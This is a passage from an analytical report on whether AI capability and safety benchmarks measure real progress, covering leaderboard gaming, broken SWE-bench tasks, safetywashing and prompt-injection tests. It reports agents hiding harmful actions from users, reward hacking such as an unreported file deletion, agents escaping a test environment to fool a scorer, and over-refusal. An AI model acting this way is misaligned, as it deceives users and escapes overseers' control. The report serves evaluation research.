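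where $s$ is the standard deviation of the noise and $m_N$ is a number that grows slowly with $N$.

| Variants tested | $m_N$ | Average bonus when $s$ is 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 points |
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 15 points |
| 27 | 2.00 | 20 points |

If the variants differ in true quality, choosing the one with the highest score also tends to pick a better model. If true quality and noise each had a standard deviation of 10 points, the best of ten scores would be about 22 points above average, and half of that lead would reflect true quality. The developer can estimate how much of the lead is real by testing the winner again.

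In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied LM Arena, then called Chatbot Arena. They reported that the site let a few developers test many variants in private and publish only the score they preferred. In a sample of match-ups from January to March 2025, they identified 27 private variants from Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, and 10 from Google. According to the study, the site also didn't guarantee that the version on the leaderboard was the one customers could use.

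The researchers then submitted two identical copies of one of their own models, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so a 17-point gap is ordinary noise. If those are 95% margins, the standard deviation is about 10 points, as in the example above. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

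Meta's gain is harder to estimate. Singh and colleagues put the simulated advantage at about 100 points from 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. By the arithmetic above, the variants' scores would need a standard deviation of about 65 points to produce the larger gain and 27 to produce the smaller. Both standard deviations are well above the noise between identical copies, so gains of that size would require real differences in how people rated the variants.

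Developers also received unequal amounts of data from the site. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI received 20.4% of the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models (models anyone can download) together received 29.7%. To test the data's effect, they fine-tuned a model with a fixed amount of training and varied the share of training data that came from the Arena. As that share rose from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from Arena questions, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but there was little benefit on other tasks.

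Singh and colleagues disclose that many of them worked at Cohere, whose models competed on the leaderboard. They began the study after noticing that the site showed one of Cohere's models less often than commercial rivals. In December 2024, after they had asked about this, the operators published a policy of showing models at a consistent rate, but the researchers still found large differences in early 2025. They also credit the operators with building a valuable public resource under heavy demand. Their experiment with identical copies doesn't depend on anyone's motives, and other developers could repeat it.

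### Faults in the test

All of these experiments depend on the test marking answers correctly. OpenAI audited two versions of SWE-bench and found that their tests often marked answers incorrectly. It published its audit of SWE-bench Verified, which it had created, in February 2026, and its audit of SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor from another group, in July.

| | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro |
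|---|---|---|
| Tasks in the set | 500 | 731 in the public part |
| Tasks that people or AI agents examined closely | 138 that OpenAI's o3 model often failed | 286 that an automatic filter flagged |
| Faulty tasks | At least 59.4% of the 138 | 200 according to AI agents and a researcher, 249 according to engineers |
| Best scores before the audit | From 74.9% to 80.9% in six months | From 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months |

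The 59.4% applies only to the tasks OpenAI chose to examine, which a strong model had failed, and not to the whole of SWE-bench Verified. It comes to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the full set. In OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the most common fault is a test that requires a detail the task never mentioned, such as the exact name of a new function. If all 82 tasks were impossible, a model that didn't cheat couldn't score above about 84%, and the last few points of progress would mean very little.

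GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, which points to contamination. In one of them, its reasoning referred to an option that the task didn't mention but that the model had learned from the software's release notes. OpenAI then had another model question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about the tasks. For some tasks, each model could reproduce the original human fix or exact details of the problem description. This shows that the models had seen some of the material, but not how much it raised their scores.

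In February OpenAI advised other developers to switch to SWE-bench Pro. The next day a post on the forum LessWrong, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, reported an audit of 100 random tasks from that benchmark. The most common fault was that tests barely checked the requested feature. In one task, the tests required a wrong answer because the software's developers had made a mistake that they corrected only later.

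Five months later, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks were broken and withdrew the company's recommendation of the benchmark. If all the broken tasks were impossible, no model could score above about 70%. The best score was 80.3%, so not all of the faults lower scores. Models must have passed some of the broken tasks, either because the tests were lenient or because the models guessed the hidden requirement or had seen the answer. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro after finding that some models copied fixes from the projects' change histories.

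OpenAI competes on both benchmarks, so it has an interest in which ones the industry uses. It chose the Verified tasks for its audit by looking at where its own model failed, which tends to find tests that are too strict and miss those that are too lenient. But it reported contamination in its own model as well as its rivals', and the forum audit had found serious faults in SWE-bench Pro while OpenAI was still recommending it. The finding that many tasks are broken is therefore fairly secure, but the exact percentage depends on the reviewers. OpenAI's engineers counted about a quarter more broken tasks than its AI-assisted review did.

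### Which gains survived

Almost all of the improvement in image recognition carried over to a new test set, as did the leading 2024 models' gains in school mathematics. Newer base models lost most of their lead on multiple-choice tests once all the models had equal practice, and a model tuned on Arena questions gained little elsewhere. The rise in SWE-bench scores is somewhere in between, since the models clearly learned to fix code but nobody can say how much of the last 20 or 30 points comes from skill.

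A benchmark designer can prevent some of these problems. For the email test, the university group could write new attacks after each developer has finalized its model, hide them in more than one kind of message, and have someone solve every task before using it. It could also require each company to name the version it will release before seeing any score. A fall in the attack success rate under those conditions would be much better evidence that North's assistant had become safer, though only against the kinds of attack the group had written.

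## Whether safety benchmarks measure something developers can separately improve

A gain that holds up on new attacks may still not come from safety work. North's newer assistant might resist planted instructions because a more capable model keeps better track of who wrote which part of a message. In that case, the email test would give North no reason to do anything it wasn't already doing to sell a more capable product. Safety benchmarks can steer effort only if developers can improve the tested behaviour beyond what general progress in capability achieves, and if those improvements affect the score.

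### The case for competing on safety

Such benchmarks were rare when Duan (2022) argued in *Race to the Top* that making them should be a high priority. To build one, a designer has to turn a vague worry such as dishonesty into tasks researchers can attempt, and everyone can then see which methods work. A score also gives researchers outside the small safety field something to publish. Duan especially had researchers in China in mind, because a technical contest is less political than most other ways of working together on AI risk. Auditors and regulators also need measures, because without them an audit depends heavily on the auditor's judgement.

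Duan argues that companies want their systems to be both impressive and safe, and that benchmarks influence what people find impressive. A respected safety score would therefore bring prestige to safety work. Rinehart (2026), in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment*, argues that the pressure to release new models has already given companies strong reasons to build better alignment tools. If so, companies would do some safety work without any benchmark, and a benchmark should get credit only for the rest.

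Duan also expected that too few good safety benchmarks would be built. The designer of an honesty test has to decide what it means for a model to believe something, find tasks that reveal it, and get access to leading models to set the difficulty. Few new benchmarks attract users, so a junior researcher takes less risk by trying for a higher score on an established one. Companies may prefer a weak test or none, because a good one could force them to spend more on safety than they planned or make their models look bad. Governments have better motives but, in Duan's view, lack the technical skill.

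Some of the objections come from Duan's own essay. A crude honesty test may penalise only obvious lies, which favours models that hide their dishonesty. Work on truthfulness may make models more capable in general. A malicious developer could use an honesty test to train a model to be as dishonest as possible. Duan replies that bad benchmarks rarely become influential, that critics can fault a published test more easily than a vague "best practice", and that even a flawed contest brings people and money into the field. The first reply now looks too optimistic, since SWE-bench Verified was a standard coding test for well over a year before OpenAI's audit found many faulty tasks.

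False reassurance is a greater danger with safety tests than with coding tests. According to *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic cite tests of dangerous capabilities as evidence that their models are safe. The models often seem to perform strongly on these tests, yet the companies usually don't explain why the results support that conclusion. A test with a weak link to harm can also cause false alarm. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* concludes that existing tests aren't strong evidence that language models can help amateurs develop bioweapons, partly because the tests arguably miss important physical obstacles. Epoch AI still thought Anthropic was largely justified in adding precautions, because the results made the risk plausible.

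### Measuring the overlap with general capability

In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues examined whether safety benchmarks measure anything that ordinary capability benchmarks don't. They started with a table of 26 chat models' scores on 12 capability benchmarks, including MMLU, GSM8K and HellaSwag. They rescaled each benchmark's scores to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so that a benchmark with widely spread scores wouldn't dominate.

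They then used principal component analysis, a method that finds the weighted sum of the columns on which the models differ most. If $B$ is the rescaled table and $p$ is the list of weights, the capability score of model $i$ is

$$c_i = (Bp)_i.$$

This one number accounted for 70.8% of the variation in the table. Llama-3 70B Instruct scored 4.58, for example, and the far smaller Qwen-1.5 0.5B-Chat scored −7.56.

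Next, Ren and colleagues ran the safety benchmarks on the same models and reversed some scores so that a higher one always meant a safer model. For each safety benchmark they calculated Spearman's rank correlation with the capability score. With $m$ models and no ties, this is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{m(m^2-1)},$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between model $i$'s rank on capability and its rank on safety. Suppose the five most capable email assistants, in order, come second, first, third, fourth and fifth on resistance to planted instructions. The squared differences add up to 2, and the correlation is 0.9. If they come third, fifth, first, fourth and second instead, the sum is 26 and the correlation is −0.3.

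| Safety benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Conversation that people would prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Similar decisions for people of different age, sex and race | 0.33 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting prompts written to get around safeguards | −0.31 |
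| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful and power-seeking choices in text games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not echoing the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biosecurity part | Lacking knowledge relevant to biological weapons | −0.88 |

The capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.675 with one another, so ETHICS and TruthfulQA ranked the models much as another capability test would. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks they studied were closely correlated with general capability. They got similar results when they replaced the capability score with training compute, which they could estimate for 21 of the models.

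The figures near zero are less certain. With 26 unrelated models, a correlation between about −0.39 and 0.39 could arise by chance, and the margin here is wider because several of the models come from the same families. The data therefore show a clear difference between TruthfulQA and the jailbreak test, but not whether more capable models were slightly better or worse at resisting jailbreaks.

The choice of metric can matter as much as the choice of subject. A well-calibrated model is right 70% of the time when it claims to be 70% sure. Researchers often measure this with the Brier score, on which lower is better. If a model always states confidence $c$ and is right a fraction $a$ of the time, its Brier score is

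$$(a-c)^2 + a(1-a).$$

Only the first term in the Brier score's decomposition measures calibration. A model that is right 60% of the time and always reports 60% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its Brier score is 0.24. An overconfident model that is right 90% of the time and always reports 100% confidence gets a better score, 0.10. Across language models, Ren and colleagues found a correlation of 0.96 between accuracy and performance on the Brier score. The correlation fell to 0.20 when they used a measure based only on the first term.

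### What the correlations can and can't settle

A developer that trains a larger model and announces a better TruthfulQA score hasn't shown that it did any safety work, because more computation alone would probably have raised the score. Ren and colleagues call presenting such a gain as progress on safety "safetywashing". They give the example of Google DeepMind, which reported results on bias questions whose text contains the answer. The designers had included those questions only as a comparison for ambiguous ones, and scores on them had a 0.77 correlation with capability.

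A property can matter even when its benchmark scores correlate highly with capability. Someone who asks a medical question is better off with a true answer, whether it came from safety training or from a larger model. A high correlation is mainly a reason to direct scarce safety effort to problems that persist or get worse as models grow, which in the data included sycophancy. Greater capability also does not make a system safer overall, since the same growth that improved truthfulness gave models more hazardous knowledge.

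A correlation across models describes what developers have already built, so it can't show whether they could improve a property separately. If no developer had worked on resistance to planted instructions, that resistance might rise and fall with general capability, even though a month's work could halve the attack success rate. The correlation would drop once some developers did that work. A correlation can also be strongly negative. WMDP's is −0.88, so its scores are as closely tied to capability as those of ETHICS, and a model can do well on it by lacking the knowledge it tests.

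A more direct experiment is to change the safety training while keeping the base model fixed. Suppose North's attack success rate fell from 20% to 4%, and North then gives its new base model the old safety training and gets 12%. The new base model accounts for eight points of the improvement and the new safety training for the other eight. Ren and colleagues doubt that researchers would keep the base model fixed in published comparisons, because they have abandoned similar rules before. They prefer metrics that control for capability automatically. That is a good reason to choose calibration error over the Brier score, but most safety properties have no metric that does this.

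The models in *Safetywashing* date from 2024 or earlier, and its correlations may not hold for current ones. Ren and colleagues suspect that some older tests of adversarial robustness measured something distinct from capability until models changed. Newer models also recognise tests more often, which creates another possible link between capability and safety scores. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a forum post by cheema (2026), discusses Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos 5.2. A judge model flagged 43% of the audit's transcripts as cases where Mythos treated the situation as a test and this shaped a substantive choice, compared with 32% for Claude Opus 5. If models behave better when they recognise a test, a more capable model could get a better safety score without being safer in ordinary use. But cheema's main complaint is that Anthropic offers little or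 no estimate of how this awareness changes behaviour, so the size and even the direction of the error are unknown.

### Common faults in 210 safety benchmarks

Duan described a shortage of safety benchmarks. Many now exist, although developers report few of the results. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 of them and recorded which risks each one covers, how it quantifies those risks, and how it connects its scores to real-world harm.

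| Feature | Benchmarks | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Uses a fixed set of data | 186 | 89% |
| Covers only known risks with predetermined triggers | 170 | 81% |
| Relies mainly or only on a pass-or-fail rate | 166 | 79% |
| Tests single exchanges, without follow-up messages | 143 | 68% |
| Bases its definitions on an outside framework, regulation or social standard | 79 | 38% |
| Spells out its blind spots | 72 | 34% |
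| Distinguishes levels of severity | 36 | 17% |
| Gives a principled reason for those levels | 14 | 7% |

Yu and colleagues coded the benchmarks by hand and treat the exact counts as indicative. Some of the features are also more serious than others. A narrow benchmark needs a known risk and a stable set of tasks to give developers a clear target and a fair comparison, but its result is misleading when read as a measure of safety in general. Ignoring severity is harder to defend, because an email assistant that forwards a newsletter to a stranger then scores as badly as one that forwards a password reset.

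To connect scores to real use, Yu and colleagues propose multiplying the failure rate by how common such requests are:

$$\text{estimated frequency} = (1 - \text{refusal rate}) \times \text{prevalence}.$$

Claude 3 Haiku, an older model, failed to refuse 2.2% of test requests about self-harm and 4.9% of those involving hate or toxicity. Requests involving hate or toxicity were also nearly three times as common in a collection of real conversations, so the estimated frequency of failures is six times as high for them. The published results for violence and sexual content are less reliable, because they match the published inputs only if the two prevalence figures are swapped. The formula also assumes that test prompts are typical of real ones and that every answer other than a refusal is a failure.

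Weighting safety results by real use can give developers a poor target. Yu and colleagues built a trial benchmark of mental-health conversations with American teenagers. In scenarios about suicide attempts, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 both gave inadequate responses 12.5% of the time. Yet the estimated burden of potential harm was about 14 times as large for GPT-5.6 Sol, mainly because the researchers estimated ChatGPT's share of users at 59% and Claude's at 3%. A regulator could reasonably use the burden estimate to decide which models to examine first, but a developer's figure would fall if it lost users, even if its model's responses did not improve.

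### Why a refusal rate is a poor measure of safety

A model can score well on many safety tests by refusing to answer. *Adversarial Robustness*, from the data company Scale AI, describes the company's former leaderboard, which ranked models by how many of 1,000 prompts drew a harmful response. A program that refused every prompt would have come first. Scale AI retired the leaderboard in January 2025.

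Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) defines a safety evaluation by whether a model's response makes harm more or less likely, and how severe the harm would be. By that definition, a refusal can be unsafe. In an example from Anthropic that Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, a model that refuses every question about suicide could get an excellent refusal score while leaving a person in crisis without support. In biology and cybersecurity, Anthropic wants models to help with legitimate requests but withhold the operational details that would enable harm.

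It therefore recommends measuring both harmful compliance and over-refusal. A simplified model shows why developers' efforts can look the same on one measure but very different on both. Suppose an assistant gives every request a suspicion score and refuses those above a threshold. The scores follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 for harmless requests and on $d$ for harmful ones.

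| Version of the assistant | $d$ | Threshold | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 | 1 | 16% | 16% |
| More cautious | 2 | 0 | 2% | 50% |
| Better at telling requests apart | 3 | 1 | 2% | 16% |

A test that counts only harmful answers gives the last two versions the same score. The developer made the more cautious one by just lowering the threshold, which took no research, and it now turns away half of its legitimate users. Only the last version has become better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, which is what a benchmark should reward.

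Scale AI's *Fortress* applies this idea to requests about weapons, terrorism and crime. Experts wrote more than 1,010 adversarial prompts and paired each with a harmless one, and each model gets a risk score and an over-refusal score. But the leaderboard ranks models by risk alone and shows over-refusal in brackets, so a model that refused everything could still come first. One solution is to rank only models that refuse fewer than, say, 5% of harmless requests. The right limit depends on how much harm a refusal does, and the designer should state that judgement openly.

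Anthropic also recommends testing whole conversations. Business Standard explains that one AI model plays the user and adapts to the answers, and the tested model fails if it responds inappropriately at any point. In one example, a user gradually presents a romance scam as an attempt to find a partner for a widowed relative. Such tests catch failures that single exchanges miss, but extra turns raise the failure rate just as extra attempts do. If each turn carries an independent 1% risk of failure, a model fails about 5% of five-turn conversations and 18% of twenty-turn conversations. Developers therefore need to use the same number of turns and the same simulated user for their results to be comparable.

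Grading becomes harder when a good response has to do more than refuse. Anthropic cautions that an AI judge may pass an answer because it includes a warning, even if it also contains harmful information. AI judges may also give higher scores to longer answers or to models from their own developer. Anthropic advises checking the judges against human experts and reporting statistical uncertainty.

Anthropic has an interest in standards that suit its own models, and these recommendations are based on its experience, not on evidence that benchmarks built this way make systems safer. They are consistent with what it has asked of others. *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation*, Anthropic's guidance for a $5 million programme of research grants, asks applicants to measure both harm and over-refusal as failures. Anthropic's *Challenges in evaluating AI systems* (2023) had already described many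 evaluation suites as limited indicators of capability or safety.

### When a gain in one quality costs another

Over-refusal is one form of displacement, and safety work can have other downsides. In the two-task economic model, the effect on the unmeasured task depended on whether the two kinds of work competed or supported each other. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) collects experiments that provide evidence on which is more common.

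The most direct test is by Kemmerzell and Schreiner, who trained image classifiers on four sets of face images and tried to improve one quality at a time. Differential privacy, which adds noise during training to hide individual data points, improved privacy on every set. It also reduced fairness, explainability and accuracy, with accuracy falling by as much as 33 percentage points. Training for fairness improved fairness only on the set with the greatest demographic imbalance, and it reduced explainability and robustness on all four. Training on more varied images to improve robustness also improved explainability and accuracy, with only small losses in privacy and fairness.

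No method in these results improved every quality, so Stanford HAI's summary that techniques for improving one quality "consistently degraded others" is literally true, but it leaves out how much the damage depended on the method. Wasif and colleagues found something similar when several hospitals trained a shared model to detect Alzheimer's disease. Adding noise to strengthen privacy reduced accuracy by 14.8 percentage points, and missed diagnoses rose most at hospitals with little data. Two encryption-based methods kept fairness more stable but needed two to three times as much computing power. For some trade-offs, a developer that can afford more computing power can therefore avoid much of the damage.

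The third study, by Cecchini and colleagues, is weaker evidence of a trade-off. It scored 11 language models and found that GPT-4 led on robustness and accuracy, while Llama 2 7B was best at avoiding toxic output. Different developers made these models with different priorities and budgets, so the result doesn't show that improving one quality made another worse. Llama 2's lead may also reflect a general tendency to refuse requests. Stanford HAI notes that the studies cover specific tasks and not general-purpose AI systems, so they can't show whether making an email assistant more resistant to planted instructions would make its summaries less accurate.

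### Designing a test so that effort buys safety

The university group could begin by keeping the word "safety" out of the email test's name, as Duan advises for almost all benchmarks. A name such as "Resistance to planted instructions" would show buyers what the score covers and make it harder for South to advertise a good result as proof of a safe product. The group would also need to weight each failure by the damage it would do, and pair every attack with a similar message containing a harmless request that the assistant should carry out.

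Before inviting developers, the group could run the test on an assistant that refuses every job, one that obeys every instruction it reads, and a small, outdated model that can barely use the mailbox. None should score well. If the refusing assistant or the outdated model scores near the top, developers will be able to raise their scores by making the product less useful. The group could then train one capable base model in several ways to resist planted instructions and see whether the scores change. If they don't, the test may be too noisy or too closely tied to general capability to reward such work.

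Along with the attack success rate, developers would report how many ordinary jobs the assistant completes and how accurate its summaries are, so that readers can see a loss in either. The hardest requirement is evidence from outside the test that customers of assistants with better scores lose less information to real attacks, after allowing for how many people use each product and how often attackers target it. To check this, the university group would need companies to disclose successful attacks on their own products.

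## Shared safety tests in use: prompt injection, misuse safeguards and hallucination

Some tests in real use closely resemble the invented email test. They cover indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email, a web page or a code file. Other public tests cover misuse safeguards, which should stop a model from helping a user who wants to do harm, and hallucination, in which a model confidently states things that aren't true.

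A test has probably changed developers' work if several developers report results on it, successive models score better on an unchanged version, and a developer says it worked toward that improvement. A large gap between two developers' scores on one date is weaker evidence of this than it looks, because the gap may be older than the test.

### A public competition on prompt injection

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin et al., 2026) describes a three-week competition that the security company Gray Swan held with OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Amazon and two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. For a share of $40,000, 464 participants attempted about 272,000 attacks on 13 models, of which 8,648 succeeded. The 41 scenarios involved agents that use tools, write code or operate a computer through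 its screen. In one, a user asks an assistant for urgent emails, and the attacker tries to make it mark a message about a contract deadline as read.

In most scenarios an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and then gave the user a reply that concealed it. A program checked the action, and a language model graded the reply. Afterwards the organisers ran a fixed set of 2,679 of the successful attacks on all the models and on Gemini 3 Pro, which had not been in the competition.

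| Model | Success rate in the competition | Success rate of the fixed set |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.5% | 2.5% |
| Kimi K2, with reasoning on | 4.8% | 30% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.5% | 45% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Not entered | 16% |

The rates in the second column are higher because every attack in the fixed set had already beaten at least one model. (Kimi K2 can't process images, so it faced 2,449 of them.)

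The concealment rule lowers the competition's published rates. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and concealed it in roughly half of those. Claude Opus 4.5 concealed about a quarter of its harmful actions, which implies that it took the harmful action in around 2% of attempts, four times its published rate. A developer could therefore lower an agent's score by training it to report what it has done, which would benefit users but would not make the agent harder to hijack.

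The results also bear on whether developers can improve resistance separately from general capability. Dziemian and colleagues compared attack success with scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, and found a weak correlation of −0.31. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both score around 85% on that test, yet attackers succeeded almost twice as often against Gemini. The researchers conclude that a model's family and training matter more than its raw capability. But with only 13 models, the data are consistent with anything from a strong negative correlation (about −0.7) to a modest positive one (about 0.3). Within the Claude family, the more capable models were also harder to attack.

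Participants chose which models to attack, and a few skilled people had a large influence on the results. The organisers hid the models' names to limit favouritism, and most models faced between 130 and 160 different attackers. A bigger difference from ordinary use is that participants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. Dziemian and colleagues treat their rates as an upper bound for attacks of this kind and warn against using them to measure the security of a deployed product.

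The two Gemini models are the closest example here of successive versions taking an unchanged test. Part of the fall from 45% to 16% comes from how the organisers chose the attacks. The set includes up to nine attacks per scenario, or at most 369 in total, that had succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro, but none chosen for succeeding against Gemini 3 Pro. Even if the older model had failed on all 369 and the newer one on none, their failure rates on the other 2,310 attacks would be about 36% and 19%. Gemini 3 Pro was therefore clearly more resistant, but the fixed set can't have been the reason, because Google released the model in 2025 and the set came out in 2026.

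### Whether system cards adopted a common test

A system card is a developer's report on a new model and the tests the developer has run on it. Gray Swan (2026) counts 11 recent system cards that cite its work, including cards from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The company also gave the sponsoring developers all the attack data from an earlier challenge with the UK institute, so that they could build evaluations for their next models. In the 2026 competition, each partner received the attacks on its own models and on open-weight models.

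Developers can cite the same company without reporting the same test. VentureBeat compared what four developers had published by the spring of 2026. For Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic used a set of attacks from Gray Swan and the UK institute. OpenAI reported a single score for GPT-5.5 on an internal test of connectors, the links between a model and outside services. Meta used AgentDojo, an academic benchmark with 97 tasks, and Google published no injection test for its Gemini 3 models. OpenAI had also switched tests. VentureBeat had earlier found results for GPT-5.2 on two others, Agent JSK and PlugInject.

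Reporting practice hadn't settled by October. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports OpenAI's figures for that model as robustness, the share of cases in which it resisted the attack, so its failure rate was 2.87%. A buyer can't compare that with a Claude figure, because the two tests used different attacks.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 has the most useful series of prompt injection results, because Anthropic ran the same test on its rivals' models. Schneier (2026) quotes the results in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*. The test contains 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios, according to The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026).

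| Developer | Earlier model: success within 15 attempts | Later model: success within 15 attempts | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.8: 5.5% | Claude Opus 5: 2.0% | 64% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5: 20.8% | GPT-5.6 Sol: 20.0% | 4% |

About two months separate the models in each pair. OpenAI's newer model resisted the attacks hardly any better than its older one, so newer models aren't automatically more resistant. Both companies had been partners in the competition and had received attack data, so having the data wasn't enough to ensure improvement either. But Anthropic publishes its results on Gray Swan's tests, while OpenAI mostly reports results from its own tests. One would expect this pattern if developers work on the tests whose results they publish.

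Other explanations also fit the pattern. Claude models already had the three lowest attack success rates in the earlier challenge, so Anthropic's lead predates the competition. Anthropic also ran its competitors' models itself and chose which comparison to publish, and a company is unlikely to publicize a test on which it does badly. OpenAI may have improved substantially on its internal test over the same two months. And if Anthropic trained Opus 5 on attacks like those in the benchmark, some of the fall to 2.0% could come from the model's familiarity with them.

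The series also cannot be extended backwards. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that single attacks on that model succeeded 4.7% of the time, on what seems to be an older and harder Gray Swan set. The same model's rate was 0.5% in the competition and 2.5% on the fixed set that followed. Joining the 4.7% to Opus 5's single-attempt rate of 0.2% would exaggerate progress, as joining the two SWE-bench task sets does.

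The evidence that developers worked on prompt injection is stronger than the evidence that a benchmark led them to do so. Willison (2026), a programmer who follows these attacks closely, thinks developers' training against injection has made it much harder, and notes that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 has a short section on the subject. He discusses an email agent running Claude Opus 4.6 that had explicit instructions never to reveal secrets or run commands because of an email, and that withstood 6,000 attempts. If those attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, the true success rate would very probably be below 0.05%. But real attackers learn from their failures, and Willison still advises against using such an agent where one successful attack could do irreversible damage.

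### The Frontier Hazard Tracker

Most public figures on model safety come from developers' own tests. On 1 December 2026 Gray Swan launched a third-party alternative, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which lists results on 17 benchmarks in 78 model reports. The company keeps the test items private.

One benchmark measures reward hacking, in which an agent cheats to complete a task or to satisfy whatever scores it. Gray Swan uses 25 scenarios and repeats each variant five times. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a run in which an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted a large file another team was still using and didn't report the deletion.

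| Benchmark | Low rates | High rates |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | GPT-6.2 Astra 0.8%, Claude Opus 5.5 4.1% | Grok 4.7 50.9%, Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8% |
| Prompt injection, within 15 attacks | Gemini 4 Argon 2.3%, Gemini 4 Carbon 2.5% | Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% |

The gap between 4% and 63% is far too large to be noise, but the order among the leaders is less certain. Faisal gives a range of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5. The score is an average over 25 scenarios, so a model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the others would score 4%. Its developer could bring the score close to zero by fixing that behaviour.

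Google's results on prompt injection complicate the case for published tests. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the easiest model to attack in the competition, and Google reported no injection test for Gemini 3, yet its Gemini 4 models now have the lowest rates in the tracker. Google evidently made progress without competing publicly on a shared test. It may have tested privately, or customers may have demanded better resistance. Google had claimed "increased resistance to prompt injections" in the Gemini 3 model card, so it was at least working on the problem.

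iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, drawing on TechCrunch's reporting, says that Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's co-founder and chief scientist, hopes the tracker will start a "race to the top" on safety. Duan used the same phrase in 2022 for what safety benchmarks might achieve. The tracker is too new to show whether it will happen. Claude Opus 5 had a reward-hacking rate of 14.1%, for example, compared with Opus 5.5's 4.1%, but Anthropic released both models before the public ranking existed.

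Developers had other reasons to reduce cheating in 2026. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while looking for ways to deceive a benchmark's automatic scorer. OpenAI would have worked on reward hacking after that even without a leaderboard. To measure the tracker's effect, Gray Swan would need to run later models on the same scenarios, and ideally on some that it never publishes. Its list of changes mentions version 2.0 of the prompt injection benchmark, and scores on that version may not be comparable with the series in Anthropic's system card.

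Gray Swan also has ties to the companies it ranks. Forbes' *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini* names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and ByteDance as clients, and reports that Kolter sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Gray Swan raised $40 million in May 2026. Part of its business is software that screens the inputs and outputs of other companies' models, so it benefits commercially when a test shows that models without such software are easy to attack.

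Gray Swan says that it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls the findings. According to Faisal, it has a written conflict-of-interest policy and publishes the data for free. The results don't simply follow its business ties. Gray Swan is developing 12 more benchmarks with Nvidia, whose Nemotron model has the worst injection score, and OpenAI leads on reward hacking but not on injection. The private test items are a harder problem because they could hide a biased selection.

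### Misuse safeguards

MLCommons, an industry consortium that also runs the main speed tests for AI hardware, publishes the misuse benchmark AILuminate. It gives each system one of five grades, from Poor to Excellent, based on how often its responses break the benchmark's rules on harmful content. The middle grades depend on how the system compares with reference models. A system is Good if it breaks the rules between 0.5 and 1.5 times as often as they do, and Very Good if it breaks them less than half as often.

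Grades are easy for a buyer to read, but they hide much of the progress that benchmarks are meant to encourage. Suppose the reference models break the rules in 2% of responses. A developer that cut its model's rate from 2.9% to 1.1% would remove more than half of the failures, but the grade would still be Good. A further cut to 0.9% would raise the grade. Developers therefore have a strong reason to work on a model that is just short of a boundary and little reason to work on any other. A system's grade can also change when MLCommons updates the reference models, even if the system stays the same.

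AILuminate's prompts are single messages. The network company Cisco tested 15 commercial models with both single prompts and longer conversations in which the attacker adapts to the answers. SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks* reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 3.6% of the time with single prompts and 16.2% in conversations. For Gemini 3 Pro, the rates were 18.1% and 73.3%. Amazon's models had lower rates in conversations than with single prompts, with Nova Micro's falling from 64.9% to 30.9%.

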